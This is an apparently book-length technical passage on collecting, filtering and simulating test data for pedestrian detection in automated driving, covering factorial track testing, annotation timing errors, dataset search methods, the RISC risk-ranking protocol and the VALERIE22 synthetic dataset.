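A car could instead save whatever looks unfamiliar, which requires no list of conditions. Reis, Ransiek and colleagues (2025) propose a score for this purpose in *A Data-Driven Novelty Score for Diverse In-Vehicle Data Recording*. *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026), which tested a different kind of novelty score, gives reason for caution. In that study, a network trained on nuScenes ranked clips by novelty. Its average precision, which is high when the wanted clips come first, was 0.89 on a mixture of datasets, against 0.50 for a random order. Within nuScenes alone it was 0.29, against 0.24 for a random order. According to the paper, the score had mostly learned to recognise which dataset a clip came from. A car using it might save everything after a change of camera, yet pass over an unusual pedestrian on a familiar street.

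### Staging scenes on a test track

A team that can't wait for a scene to occur can stage it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the framework behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives the car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver having to watch the road. In the paper's main example, a stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane. The team wants to know at what distance each sensor channel detects the vehicle, and which features of the scene change that distance.

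They call the search for these features factor screening. Sensor experts list everything that might matter, and the ODD supplies a range for each factor. The team then designs a set of runs and checks that it can carry them out safely (it can't, for example, have rain in a tunnel). Test drivers perform the runs with dummy targets. Since nobody controls the weather, the team has to choose its dates and test ground to suit. The example has four factors:

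| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways offset of the blocking vehicle | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Angle of the blocking vehicle | 0° | 30° |
| Speed of the approaching car | 8 m/s | 17 m/s |
| Rain | 0 mm/h | 3 mm/h |

The one-factor-at-a-time plan has five settings, one with all the factors low and four with a single factor high. Detection distance varies by chance, so the team repeats each setting 20 times, making 100 runs. A regression then estimates each factor's effect. Offset and speed turn out to affect detection distance, while angle and rain appear not to.

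A factorial plan tests all 16 combinations of low and high values six times each, for a total of 96 runs. It shows that the angle matters after all, and that its effect depends on the speed. Its confidence intervals are also about a third narrower than those of the one-at-a-time plan, because every run helps to estimate the effect of every factor. To estimate the effect of speed, for example, the factorial plan compares 48 runs at high speed with 48 at low speed, while the one-at-a-time plan compares 20 with 20.

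Neither set of results comes from a real track. Werling and colleagues generated both from a formula, in which each factor is −1 when low and +1 when high:

detection distance = 3 + offset − 2 × angle + 3 × speed − 2 × angle × speed + random noise

The one-at-a-time plan did not reveal the angle's effect because it turned the blocking vehicle only at low speed, where the formula's two angle terms cancel out. At high speed the terms add together, and turning the vehicle reduces the result by 8 units. Repeating the five settings ten thousand times would not have revealed this. The example is good evidence for the factorial plan, but it is not evidence about BMW's sensors.

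Testing every combination of ten two-level factors would require 1,024 runs. Werling and colleagues therefore let experts rule out some interactions in advance, and an algorithm picks the most informative runs for the rest. Like pairwise testing, this assumes that a few factors and simple interactions dominate. A hundred runs is far fewer than the 9,326 tests that Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate for a single cell. Screening needs fewer because the team looks for shifts in a distance measured in every run, whereas estimating a failure rate requires counting rare events.

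For common scenes, a team can look for the factors in ordinary driving data instead. But conditions on the road often occur together, as rain and dull light do, which makes their effects hard to separate. In Gauerhof's snow video, for example, snow coincided with poor contrast. On a track, a team could vary the colour of a dummy's coat without waiting for the weather to change.

BMW's framework uses two fleets to relate track tests to real traffic. Customers' cars show how often a scene occurs and how it varies, such as how far other vehicles stick out into the lane. Because these cars have older sensors, their data can't predict how well the new ones will perform. For that, BMW needs a development fleet with the new sensors, which also performs the staged runs. In one example, the team re-enacts a blocked lane 1,000 times to estimate how often each sensor channel fails. It draws the settings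 at random from the customer data, so common variants come up more often than rare ones.

### Aligning the sensors in time

The sensors on a car don't all measure at the same moment. A rotating lidar typically takes 100 milliseconds to complete a turn, and a camera that records 30 images a second takes three images in that time. The recording system has to timestamp every measurement using a common clock, and anyone who uses the data has to take these timestamps into account.

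*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) reports timing errors in the box annotations of widely used public datasets. All the boxes in a sample share one official time, but the lidar may have hit an object tens of milliseconds earlier or later. In one case from the Argoverse 2 dataset, the box fits laser points recorded 30 milliseconds after the official time. For a vehicle travelling at 30 metres a second, that would put the box 90 centimetres too far ahead.

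To correct the boxes, the researchers estimated each object's speed, turning and acceleration from several frames. They moved the laser points to where they would have been at the official time and refitted the boxes along a physically possible path. Some original boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place. The effect on benchmark results was larger than the usual improvement from one detection method to the next.

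The problem is smaller for pedestrians because they move more slowly. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second moves 15 centimetres during one turn of the lidar, which is still almost a third of the 50 centimetres the crossing detector is allowed.

### Producing the ground truth

Hoss and colleagues reserve the term "ground truth" for a perfect description of the scene. What testers actually have is a reference, which only needs to be closer to the truth than the component under test. They can obtain one in several ways:

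| Source | Advantage | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| People labelling the recording | No extra equipment | Objects the sensors did not capture; mistakes in labelling |
| Software that also uses later frames | Far less work | Mistakes that nobody checks |
| Additional sensors on the car | Independent check of the sensors under test | Objects hidden from the car; poor alignment |
| Satellite positioning on the other road user | Accurate to a few centimetres in the open | Interference from buildings, trees and tunnels |
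| Drone or helicopter | Can see behind parked vehicles | Objects hidden by treetops and bridges; poor alignment |
| Majority vote among the car's sensors | No labelling, so suitable for large fleets | Errors that several sensors share |

Human annotators usually work from the same data as the detector. If a van completely hides a woman, they can't label her, and the test won't count the detector's failure to find her.

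Software that labels a finished recording can use frames from before and after the one it is labelling. If a woman walks out from behind a van, the software can track her backwards and draw a box around her in an earlier frame where only her sleeve is visible. But the labelling software may share a weakness with the detector being tested. If both miss a person in a grey coat against a grey wall, the test doesn't count the detector's error. Hoss and colleagues expect lower label quality when no human checks the labels, and in practice software and people often share the work.

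Separate measuring equipment doesn't share the weaknesses of the car's own sensors, but its time and position measurements have to match the car's. At 60 km/h, a timing error of 50 milliseconds shifts a pedestrian's position relative to the car by 83 centimetres, so even a perfect detector would appear to break the 50-centimetre limit. On a test track, the pedestrian could carry a satellite receiver, but Hoss and colleagues point out that pedestrians have to wear the equipment as a backpack, which changes how they look to the other sensors.

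A majority vote is attractive for large fleets because it needs no annotators or extra equipment. If two sensors report a pedestrian and the third doesn't, the third has probably missed one. However, Werling and colleagues note that stationary objects can be hard to distinguish from the background in both radar and lidar data. If both sensors miss the object and the camera detects it, the vote counts the camera's correct detection as a false alarm.

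Errors in the reference matter more as the detector gets better. If the detector misses one real pedestrian in 10,000, and the reference contains one non-existent pedestrian for every 10,000 real ones, half of the apparent misses are errors in the reference.

### Replaying the recordings

Once the team has raw data and a reference, it can feed the data into each new version of the software and compare the output with the reference. Werling and colleagues record all the inputs on the track so that they don't have to repeat every run after a software update. Engineers can also add errors during replay, for example by falsifying the car's measurement of its own speed to see how this changes the detection distance.

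To test a new version of the perception software on recorded data, the team has to keep the raw sensor data, since the new version can't use a list of objects produced by the old one. Compression saves space, but if it discards detail, the network's input will differ slightly from what it would have received on the road.

A replayed recording doesn't respond to changes in the software. Suppose the old software detected a woman at 40 metres and the new version detects her at 55. The real car would now brake earlier and see her from different distances, but the recording stays the same. Replay shows when the new version would have detected her, but engineers need a simulation or another drive to learn how the car would have behaved. The sensors and their positions are also fixed in the recording, so a team that moves the camera has to record again.

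Frequently replaying recorded data brings back the danger that developers gradually tune the software to the test. Werling and colleagues recommend restricting the developers' access to the validation data.

### What recording costs

Abbaspour and colleagues list driving, storage, annotation and model training among the costs that a collection plan should minimise. Prices vary between projects, but a team can work out how much of each it needs and apply its own prices.

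Recording rare scenes takes a great deal of driving. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset of unusual situations, was drawn from logs covering 6,391,012 miles. Software selected 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of them, or roughly one mile in every 3,100 driven. If a test car and its driver cost €3 a mile (an assumed price), each useful mile would cost more than €9,000 before anyone labelled it. A manufacturer that records with customers' cars avoids most of this expense, because the owners would have driven anyway.

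Labelling is also laborious. An hour of video at 30 images a second contains 108,000 images. At one minute per image, labelling them all would take 1,800 hours, about a year's work for one person. Teams can reduce this work by using software or labelling fewer images.

Removing duplicates helps only a little. *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines objects that appear in two overlapping cameras. In Argoverse 2, removing the redundant labels cut the total by about 4% to 9% and left every object with at least one label. The study concerned training data. In a test set, the second view may be worth keeping because a detector can find a pedestrian in one camera and miss them in the other.

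Most of the cost of recording on a test track is people's time. If a run takes ten minutes, including setting up the next one, 100 runs take about two working days and 1,000 take about four weeks.

### Conditions that recordings miss

Bernhard (2024) observes in *Adaptive scenario selection for simulative testing of perception functions in automated driving* that recordings from driving become repetitive over time, while dangerous situations and extreme weather remain rare.

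Some gaps in a dataset come from when and where the team usually records. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) used nuScenes to decide which driving conditions were rare, treating everything outside the most common 80% as rare. Since 88% of the scenes took place by day, night counted as rare. Night is common in reality, so a team could fill this gap by recording after dark. To fill a gap in snow, it may have to wait for winter or travel. Clips from the European Union, where BMW began its programme, don't show the British roads for which the crossing detector is designed.

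Teams can't ask a person to step in front of a moving car, so they use dummies, but a few dummies can't match the variety of real people's clothes, builds and movements. Hoss and colleagues add that staged scenes may lack realism, particularly when testers try to reproduce rain.

Privacy rules limit what a team can keep. Nicolas (2026) reports in *BMW sammelt künftig Kameraaufnahmen aus Kundenfahrzeugen* that BMW customers' cars can send unaltered video starting in mid-September 2026. According to BMWBlog, BMW obscures faces and number plates where technically possible before its employees view a clip, and deletes the vehicle's identification number when the data arrive. Deleting the number protects the owner but makes it harder to prevent clips from the same car from appearing in both the training and the test data.

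Stricter limits can make data useless for testing perception. *Processing and Analyzing Real-World Driving Data* (2025) describes records from 1,875 Hyundai customer cars that covered more than a million kilometres. The locations are rounded to protect the drivers, and there is only one sample per second, so a car at 60 km/h travels almost 17 metres between samples. Researchers can use such records to study how people drive, but they can't run a pedestrian detector on them.

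Recordings also become less relevant with age, and Reis and colleagues cite new kinds of vehicle, including small electric ones, as a reason. A change of sensor or calibration can make even a recent recording unsuitable. Old recordings can still show how often a situation arises. A team can also search them for scenes it would otherwise have to record again, provided it checks that the sensors are similar enough.

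## Filtering existing datasets

A company that has run test cars for years may already have recorded the scene it needs without knowing where to find it. Yu, Scheidegger and Bakker (2021), in *Safety-driven data labelling platform to enable safe and responsible AI*, estimate that a typical development vehicle records 10 terabytes a day, while the core dataset a team selects for labelling holds about 20 terabytes, equal to two days' output from one car.

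A filter attaches tags such as "night" or "pedestrian behind a van" to recordings and returns those whose tags match a request. Its precision is the share of returned recordings that really match, and its recall is the share of all matching recordings that it returns. Low precision wastes reviewers' time, but they notice it. Low recall is harder to notice because nobody looks at the recordings the filter left out.

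### Stored metadata and simple rules

The easiest way to filter a dataset is by the information stored with each recording. Software can calculate the sun's height from the time and position, and look up the type of road on a map. These tags describe the car's surroundings, so they may not match the image. For example, a clip recorded in a tunnel at noon is tagged "day" even if the image is dark.

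People can also add tags by hand. *BDD100K* (2018) describes a large public collection of driving videos in which each image has one tag for the weather, one for the type of scene and one for the time of day. The tags have no levels of severity, so a filter cannot separate drizzle from a downpour. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) uses the tags to form six groups: city streets, highways and residential areas, each by day and by night. It excludes images with an undefined scene or time. The study tests person detection only in groups with at least 200 images and 500 people, and three of the six qualify. Residential streets at night do not qualify, even though only two conditions define the group, and adding another, such as rain or a parked van, would leave even fewer images.

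Rules based on image statistics need no stored information. They calculate statistics from the pixels and use thresholds to assign tags. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, tags a frame as night if its average brightness is low and many of its pixels are dark, and as blurred if it has few sharp edges. A black lorry that fills the picture could trigger the night tag, and fog could trigger the blur tag. Hüger's blur threshold is also relative. It marks the least sharp 10% of frames in any collection, however sharp they are.

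Other rules start from the output of an object detector. A short bounding box suggests a small or distant pedestrian, and many boxes suggest a crowd. If a person's box touches a vehicle's box, the vehicle may be hiding part of the person, but the person could just as well be standing in front of it in full view. If the detector misses the person, the frame gets none of these tags.

### Searching with text

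Image-language models let engineers search for things that no rule describes. A common kind turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture's embedding is close to those of phrases that fit it. The team computes the embeddings of its pictures once. The software then ranks all the pictures by how close they are to each query, such as "person on a skateboard". The ranking has no natural cutoff, so someone has to decide how far down to look.

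*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for rare things. It combined 423,798 frames from 11 public datasets, and annotators searched every frame for 90 rare classes, including skateboards, wheelchairs and fog. The manual search took eight months and, at more than a minute per image, over 7,000 hours of work, which a good search method would save.

The searches performed poorly. For a class that appears in 100 images, the best model's top 100 results would contain about 18 of them on average. Its mean average precision was 14.27%, and it did worst on signs, with 4%. Some errors arose because many of the objects are tiny and most of the models work on downscaled images. In other cases the models confused related things, such as when they returned ambulances in a search for medical staff or mistook dirty windscreens for fog.

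A different kind of model answers questions about a picture, so it can assign tags directly. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on 232 concepts from the description of an ODD, with ten pictures of each. The best recall was 73%. Recall depended heavily on the wording of the request. One model found 40% of the concepts when given the whole list at once, and 73% when the researchers divided the list among five "experts" and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

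These figures are probably too high for ordinary recordings, because the researchers chose pictures that show their concept clearly, mostly in daylight. They also counted only one correct concept per picture, so the test didn't measure false tags. On the other hand, newer models now outperform GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among those tested.

Accuracy can make a tagger look much better than it is. If 95 of 100 pictures show daylight, a model that answers "day" every time is 95% accurate but finds no night scenes. In *Scenario Understanding of Traffic Scenes Through Large Visual Language Models* (2025), one model tagged the time of day with 90.7% accuracy, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 54.1 out of 100. For weather, the best accuracy was 76.7%, with an F1 score of 37.5. A team looking for rare conditions should therefore ask for the precision and recall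 of each tag it plans to use.

### Mining for traffic scenarios

Some requests are for events that unfold over several seconds, such as a pedestrian stepping out in front of a turning car, and can't be met by searching single images. Scenario mining instead searches tracks, which record where each road user was at each moment, for the movements that make up the event.

*RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) uses a language model to turn a description into a short program that searches the tracks. The program combines functions from a set of 28, such as "turning" or "changing lanes", and lists the road users that match the description and the times at which they match. On human-annotated tracks, the method had a balanced accuracy of 80.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of matching moments found and the share of other moments rejected, so guessing scores 50%. On tracks from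 automatic trackers, the method scored 69% to 75%. Comparing embeddings of each road user's picture and the description scored only 51% to 57%.

Wrong results can come from the program or from the tracks. A language model may confuse "bicycle in front of a car" with "car in front of a bicycle", or set a limit so strict that nothing qualifies. A tracker may lose a pedestrian behind a van and count her as a new person when she reappears. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that addresses both problems. It repairs broken tracks, runs each program on real recordings and revises the program if the results look wrong. It also uses an image-language model for things that tracks don't contain, such as weather. Its balanced accuracy of 77.2% was the best in the 2026 contest.

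An accuracy of 77% is still too low to find rare events without a lot of checking. Suppose an event occupies 100 of 10,000 moments, and the software finds 77% of the matching moments and rejects 77% of the others. It returns 77 correct moments and 2,277 wrong ones, so a reviewer has to check about 31 results for each correct one.

Thresholds are hard to set because a language model can describe "cutting in" but lacks information about how the distances look in a particular car's data. *Driving Video Retrieval for Complex Queries with Structured Grounding* (Yao, Garg and colleagues, 2026) fits the thresholds to 1,147 separate dashcam videos. On one collection, the full system's first result was correct for 26.8% of queries, compared with 14.6% for the best embedding search. At least one of its first ten results was correct for 73.2% of queries, compared with 65.9% without the fitting. This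 is good enough for an engineer who needs one example of a bus cutting in, but not for finding every example.

Teams can also rank scenes by danger instead of using a description. A common measure is time to collision, the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they approach each other. In *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that such measures treat vehicles in pairs and handle hidden road users poorly. On one dataset, their learned ranking placed a hazardous scene above a harmless one in about 79% of comparisons. When testing perception, how hard road users are to detect also matters. A pedestrian detector may easily handle a near-collision in clear daylight but struggle to detect a woman in grey waiting by a grey wall.

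### Ranking frames by risk

Hüger, who works at Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, combines several easily obtained tags in a protocol called Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC). It is meant for a team that can inspect only a small part of its data and wants to focus on risky conditions.

The first step is a list of such conditions. Hüger asked the language model GPT-5.5 Thinking for 15 to 25 of them in German city traffic, then kept those that simple rules could recognise. The rules couldn't reliably recognise interactions at pedestrian crossings, so that suggestion dropped out, although it is exactly where Gauerhof's detector has to work. Each condition that remained defines a risk slice, a named subset of the frames. Its weight follows the formula

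weight ∝ severity × exposure × overreliance ÷ detectability

Severity is how bad a miss could be, and exposure is how plausible the condition is in the ODD. Detectability is how easy the condition should be for the detector. Overreliance is the danger that good average performance makes people trust the system too much. The weights reflect Hüger's judgement, not accident data. A frame's risk score is the sum of the weights of its slices, plus an optional term for signs such as detector uncertainty. A frame with small pedestrians, a crowd and possible occlusion scores 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.23 = 0.46.

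Hüger applied this to 1,000 frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset, a public driving dataset, and selected the 200 with the highest scores. The table compares them with 200 random frames. A frame can belong to several slices.

| Risk slice | Weight | Frames in the pool of 1,000 | Among 200 random frames | Among the 200 top-ranked frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person close to a vehicle (possible occlusion) | 0.23 | 122 | 30 | 122 |
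| Night or low light | 0.19 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 0.15 | 249 | 47 | 166 |
| Glare | 0.11 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Crowd | 0.08 | 26 | 4 | 25 |
| Blur | 0.05 | 100 | 19 | 21 |

Hüger then ran a small pedestrian detector, YOLOv8n, on the selected frames and compared its output with the dataset's annotations. A frame counted as a critical failure if it lay in at least one risk slice and the detector missed at least one pedestrian in it. Critical failures made up 34.0% of the random set, 35.0% of a set chosen by a simple hand-written rule, and 98.5% of the risk-ranked set.

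### How much of the gain comes from the definition

Most of the increase from 34.0% to 98.5% follows from the definition of a critical failure, so it is weaker evidence for the ranking than it appears. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 lie in no risk slice and can't count as critical failures, however many pedestrians the detector misses in them. A random sample of 200 frames contains on average about 73 of the other 366, so its expected score is at most about 37%. The actual sample scored 34.0% (68 frames). The risk-ranked set could reach 100% because all its frames came from the slices.

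A fairer comparison would draw 200 frames at random from the 366. Hüger didn't do this, but we can estimate the result from the published numbers. If 68 of about 73 slice frames contained a miss, such a sample would score about 93%. The ranking order would then account for five or six percentage points of the gain, and the restriction to risk slices for the other 59. Even the five or six points are uncertain, because the random sample could easily have contained 68 or 79 slice frames instead of 73, which would change the estimate from 93% to 100% or 86%.

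The detector also missed 95.5% of the annotated pedestrians in the random set, so almost any frame with several people contained a miss. It missed 87.3% in the risk-ranked set, which means the supposedly harder frames were slightly easier per pedestrian. Hüger warns against interpreting this as better robustness and describes the results as a measure of how many failures an inspection finds. The protocol is useful for that purpose, since a reviewer who wants misses in the listed conditions gets 197 frames instead of 68. The experiment is much weaker evidence that the risk weights identify the frames on which a detector does worst.

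The weights even removed one of the risky conditions, glare, as none of the pool's three frames with glare made the top 200. A frame with glare alone scores 0.11, while each of the 249 frames with a small pedestrian scores at least 0.15, which is enough to fill the top 200. Hüger had given glare a lower weight partly because it was rare in the pool, but a team looking for gaps in its data would want to give rare conditions more weight. Hüger suggests quotas for each slice as future work, and a quota of three would have kept all the glare frames.

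### Tags that share the detector's weaknesses

In the RISC experiment, the detector under test also supplied the tags for occlusion, small pedestrians and crowds. The experiment used the dataset's independent annotations to count misses, but its selection of frames depended on the detector. Each of the three tags requires the detector to detect at least one person, so a frame in which it misses every pedestrian gets none of them. Unless that frame is dark, blurred or full of glare, its risk score is 0 and it ranks last. This probably helps to explain the lower miss rate in the risk-ranked set.

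A larger detector can do the tagging instead, since tagging doesn't have to run in real time. Hüger also allows disagreement between models to raise a frame's score. But both remedies fail on scenes that are difficult for all the models. If they all miss a pedestrian, they agree, and the frame stays at the bottom of the ranking.

Missed detections harm search results more when they persist over consecutive frames than when they are isolated. When Yao and colleagues removed half of the detections at random, the share of queries with a correct result in the first ten fell only from 73.2% to 70.2%. When they removed detections of the same object over consecutive frames, the share fell to 62.6%. The comparison isn't exact because they removed detections at a higher rate in the second test, but the result makes sense, since software can fill a one-frame gap in a track but has no track to search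 if the detector never finds the pedestrian.

To learn what a filter overlooks, people have to inspect some of the recordings it rejected. If they check 300 random ones and find no pedestrian behind a vehicle, they can be about 95% confident that such scenes make up less than 1% of the rejected recordings. If the filter rejected a million recordings, almost 10,000 of them could still contain such a scene.

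### Conditions that the pool lacks

Even perfect tags would not have found more night frames in Hüger's experiment, because the pool had only two and the ranking selected both. If 0.2% of frames were again taken at night, a team that wanted 100 night frames would need a pool of 50,000.

RISC deals with this by requiring the team to state, when it publishes its result, which slices have too few frames to support a conclusion. This is more honest than reporting a single average, but it doesn't supply the missing frames. To get them, the team has to record at night, simulate night scenes or find somebody else's recordings. If it enriches the set with rare frames in any of these ways, it must correct for the selection before it estimates a failure rate.

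### Reusing public datasets

Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, found 647 papers from 2012 to 2026 that introduce new real-world driving datasets, from nearly 50 countries. Most research uses only a few of these datasets, recorded in a handful of cities in the United States, Germany and Singapore. A recent segmentation model they tested on less familiar data failed on emergency vehicles with a regional design and on road surfaces in bad weather. They give examples but no failure rates, though the examples are reason enough to look for weaknesses using less familiar data.

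Whether existing data can support a safety claim depends on how closely they match the system being validated. Differences in sensors are often the first obstacle. Yoo and colleagues cite work in which small changes in camera position made detection much worse, so a detector may miss an object in another team's recording because the camera was mounted at a different height. The timing of the labels also matters, because Gauerhof's requirement allows a miss in at most one frame in five, and a team can check this only on consecutive labelled frames. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that BDD100K has boxes for only one frame per video. The nuScenes dataset has labels twice a second, and a car at 60 km/h travels more than eight metres between them.

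The country where a dataset was recorded affects what its pictures contain. BDD100K shows American streets, while EuroCity Persons, another public dataset, covers 31 cities in up to 12 European countries. For a detector meant for British roads, the American recordings have traffic on the wrong side and different crossings, but they may still contain useful examples of people in rain or behind vans.

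Labelling rules also differ. Embacher and colleagues label objects that are up to 90% hidden, whereas the example requirement from Abbaspour and colleagues sets the limit at 70%. Failing to detect a pedestrian who is 80% hidden can count as a miss under the first rule, while detecting her may count as a false alarm under the second. Teams that combine datasets have to choose one rule and relabel whatever doesn't fit, which reduces the saving from reusing existing data.

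Test data filtered from an existing dataset can also contain that dataset's labelling errors. *Improving Predictive Performance and Calibration by Weight Fusion in Semantic Segmentation* (2022) reports numerous errors in BDD100K's pixel-by-pixel labels. The labelling tool had apparently assigned the wrong class to correctly outlined objects, and the researchers corrected the labels before using them. Popular datasets are also risky because the detector's developers may already have trained it on them.

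Finally, the team needs the right to use the data and to keep them. A research-only licence may rule out using them in a commercial safety case, and according to Yoo and colleagues, data under incompatible licences can't be combined. Download links also break when students graduate or grants run out. The safety case must remain checkable for as long as the vehicles are on the road, so the team should check that the licence allows it to store its own copy.

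## Generating test data in simulators by varying parameters

In a simulator, a team can build a scene it has no recording of, such as a woman in a grey coat half hidden by a van in light rain. It can then change only the coat's colour to red and test whether the detector now finds her, a controlled comparison that is impossible in real traffic.

### From a scene description to a labelled image

The team first writes a scene description, a file that lists the street, the objects in it, the light and the camera. Some entries are fixed, and the others are parameters, each with a range of possible values. The ranges below are invented, but they would suit the crossing detector.

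| Parameter | Range | Values on a coarse grid |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the pedestrian | 10 to 60 m | 6 |
| Clothing | 10 outfits | 10 |
| Height of the sun | 0 to 60° | 7 |
| Rain | 0 to 6 mm/h | 4 |
| Share of the body hidden | 0 to 80% | 5 |

Testers cannot set occlusion directly because it depends on the positions of the objects and the camera. If a woman 50 centimetres wide stands just behind a van that partly hides her, moving the van sideways by 10 centimetres changes the hidden share of her by about 20 percentage points. Testers have to place the van, measure the occlusion and adjust the van's position.

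A renderer then calculates the image. Many simulators use game engines, which produce several images a second. Grau and Hagn (2023) point out in *VALERIE22* that game engines simplify the lighting to reach this speed. Grau and Hagn use a slower renderer that follows the physics of light more closely.

A rendered image is cleaner than a photograph, so a sensor model adds the flaws of a real camera, such as noise and blur. The team can also swap the sensor, which it can't do with a recording. *Evaluation Framework for Sensor Configuration Impact on Deep Learning-Based Perception* (Gamage and Donzella, 2025) compared a simulated camera and radar with different fields of view, but the software it tested predicts the paths of other vehicles and doesn't detect pedestrians.

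The labels come from the simulated scene. Schuster, Hagmanns and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic data generation for the continuous development and testing of autonomous construction*, render each camera view twice. In the second version, every object has a flat colour instead of its normal surface, so a program can identify what each pixel shows.

Simulators can label more objects than a detector should be expected to find. Hemion, Hengsbach and colleagues (2024), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, a dSPACE project report, compared the KITTI driving dataset with a simulated copy of some of its scenes. The copy had boxes around cars that nobody could make out in the image. A test that uses those boxes counts a miss when a detector sensibly reports nothing there. The researchers kept only the boxes that appeared in both datasets for their comparison.

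### Choosing the parameter values

A full grid over the five parameters above has 6 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 5 = 8,400 images. Adding five street widths would raise that to 42,000. A grid over one or two parameters needs few images and is easy to read. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes moving a single pedestrian around a scene in the CARLA simulator and plotting the network's score at each position. The network did better when the pedestrian was nearby, as expected, but the plot wasn't symmetrical, so something besides distance mattered. According to the article, a low score at one position may be due to a combination of position, contrast and occlusion rather than position alone.

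A grid also leaves gaps. If the detector fails only when the sun is between 12 and 17 degrees high, a grid with steps of 10 degrees never reveals it, however many coats the team tries. Random sampling avoids this, because 8,400 random images have 8,400 different sun heights. It also supports a statistical statement. If *n* independent random images produce no failure, the team can be 95% confident that

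share of the sampled parameter space that fails < about 3 ÷ *n*

This figure is a share of the parameter ranges in the table. In those ranges, a sun on the horizon is as common as one at an elevation of 40 degrees, so the figure isn't a failure rate in traffic.

Covering every pair of values takes at least 70 images, because there are 10 outfits and 7 sun heights. If all the images pass, no pair of listed values makes the detector fail every time. A pair that causes failures only in heavy rain could still pass if the test combined it only with dry weather.

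To estimate how often the perception system fails in traffic, the team can sample parameter values at the frequencies found there. The team needs to know which conditions occur together, such as rain, dull light and umbrellas, because sampling each parameter separately would lose that connection. If 3,000 images sampled this way produce no failure, the failure rate in the simulated traffic is probably below 0.1%. A combination that affects one pedestrian in 10,000 will probably not appear in those 3,000 images.

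A search steered towards failures uses each result to choose the next image. Suppose the detector's confidence in detecting the woman falls from 0.9 to 0.6 as the sun's elevation drops from 40 to 20 degrees. The search tries 10 degrees next, and may reach a failure after a few dozen images. It may also use all its allotted images varying the sun's elevation and never try the white coat. The failures it finds are useful to developers, but their number is a poor measure of how common failures are, because the search favours conditions likely to cause them.

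| Rule for choosing values | What the team can claim if nothing fails | What it may have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | The detector passed at every grid point | Failures between the points |
| Random, even across the ranges | Failures fill less than about 3 ÷ *n* of the parameter space | Small regions, even if they are common in traffic |
| Every pair of values | No listed pair always causes a failure | Failures that need three or more conditions |
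| Real-world frequency | The failure rate in simulated traffic is below about 3 ÷ *n* | Rare combinations |
| Search for failures | This search found none within its budget | Failures away from the path it took |

The second and fourth claims hold with 95% confidence. All five claims are about the simulated detector test, so they may not hold for real cameras.

### The VALERIE22 dataset

Grau and Hagn of Intel Labs built VALERIE22 for KI Absicherung, a German research project on validating pedestrian detection. Their pipeline varies the data in three stages. The first builds a street and places people, cars and trees in it at random, according to set densities. The second keeps the street and changes parameters such as the time of day or the position of the camera. The third changes the sensor. A team can therefore vary the street and the lighting independently.

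In these stages, the parameter values come from a grid or from random draws. The control software can also reduce the step size where the result changes from acceptable to failed, which is a simple form of steered search.

One group of images in the dataset has seven settings for the pavement, from 1 to 15 metres, 150 street widths from 3 to 24 metres, and times of day from 6:00 to 20:00. If the widths are evenly spaced, neighbouring streets differ by only 14 centimetres, which is a very fine step for something that probably affects a pedestrian detector less than clothing does. Grau and Hagn don't list rain among the variations for the main groups, so the dataset would not help with the rainy part of the crossing example.

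The sensor model starts from an image with a much wider range of brightness than an ordinary picture file can store. It adds random noise, sets the exposure from the image's brightness distribution, and applies gamma correction, the uneven scaling of brightness that cameras use. It also adds blur and chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes caused by a lens bending different colours by different amounts. Grau and Hagn tuned these effects to resemble the camera behind Cityscapes, a public dataset of European streets, so a team with another camera would have to tune them again. Grau and Hagn's dataset contains the images with and without the sensor effects, so testers can check how much the effects alone change a detector's output.

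The labels are unusually detailed. One sample record describes a person 70 metres from the camera who would fill 315 pixels in full view, but another object hides all but six of them. The record has one box for the whole person and another, two pixels by three, for the visible part. It identifies the object in the way, so a tester could exclude this person or find every pedestrian hidden by a van. The records also include the contrast between a person and their surroundings. Gauerhof's team could have used that number to sort the frames of the snow video, with little need to inspect them by eye.

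VALERIE's developers used the pipeline to look for people a detector misses. They rendered 2,640 images and counted only pedestrians who should have been easy to detect because they were large in the image and at least three quarters visible. The detector missed six of the person models at least some of the time. It never detected a doctor in white hospital clothes, and two people in traditional Arab dress were among those it missed most often. The developers suspect that the training data contained nobody dressed like this. A team could hardly have learned this much from recordings, where the doctor might appear once, far away and behind a car.

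The quality of simulated data also depends heavily on the library of 3D models. Grau and Hagn trained segmentation networks on different parts of VALERIE22 and of SynPeDS, an earlier synthetic dataset, and tested them on real images from Cityscapes. Networks recognised people better when the training images contained more different person models. Adding frames that reused the same models helped much less, and one large addition to SynPeDS made the overall results worse, apparently because it also placed pedestrians in unrealistic positions. This experiment was on training, but the same reasoning applies to testing, where a set of 10,000 images with 20 person models tests the detector on only 20 people.

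### Barrels on a landfill site

There are far fewer public datasets for construction machinery than for cars, so simulation is more attractive. Schuster and colleagues worked on a 24-tonne autonomous excavator that has to recognise waste barrels on a landfill site. The barrels may be rusty, dented, half buried or covered in mud, and rain, fog, dust or smoke may obscure them.

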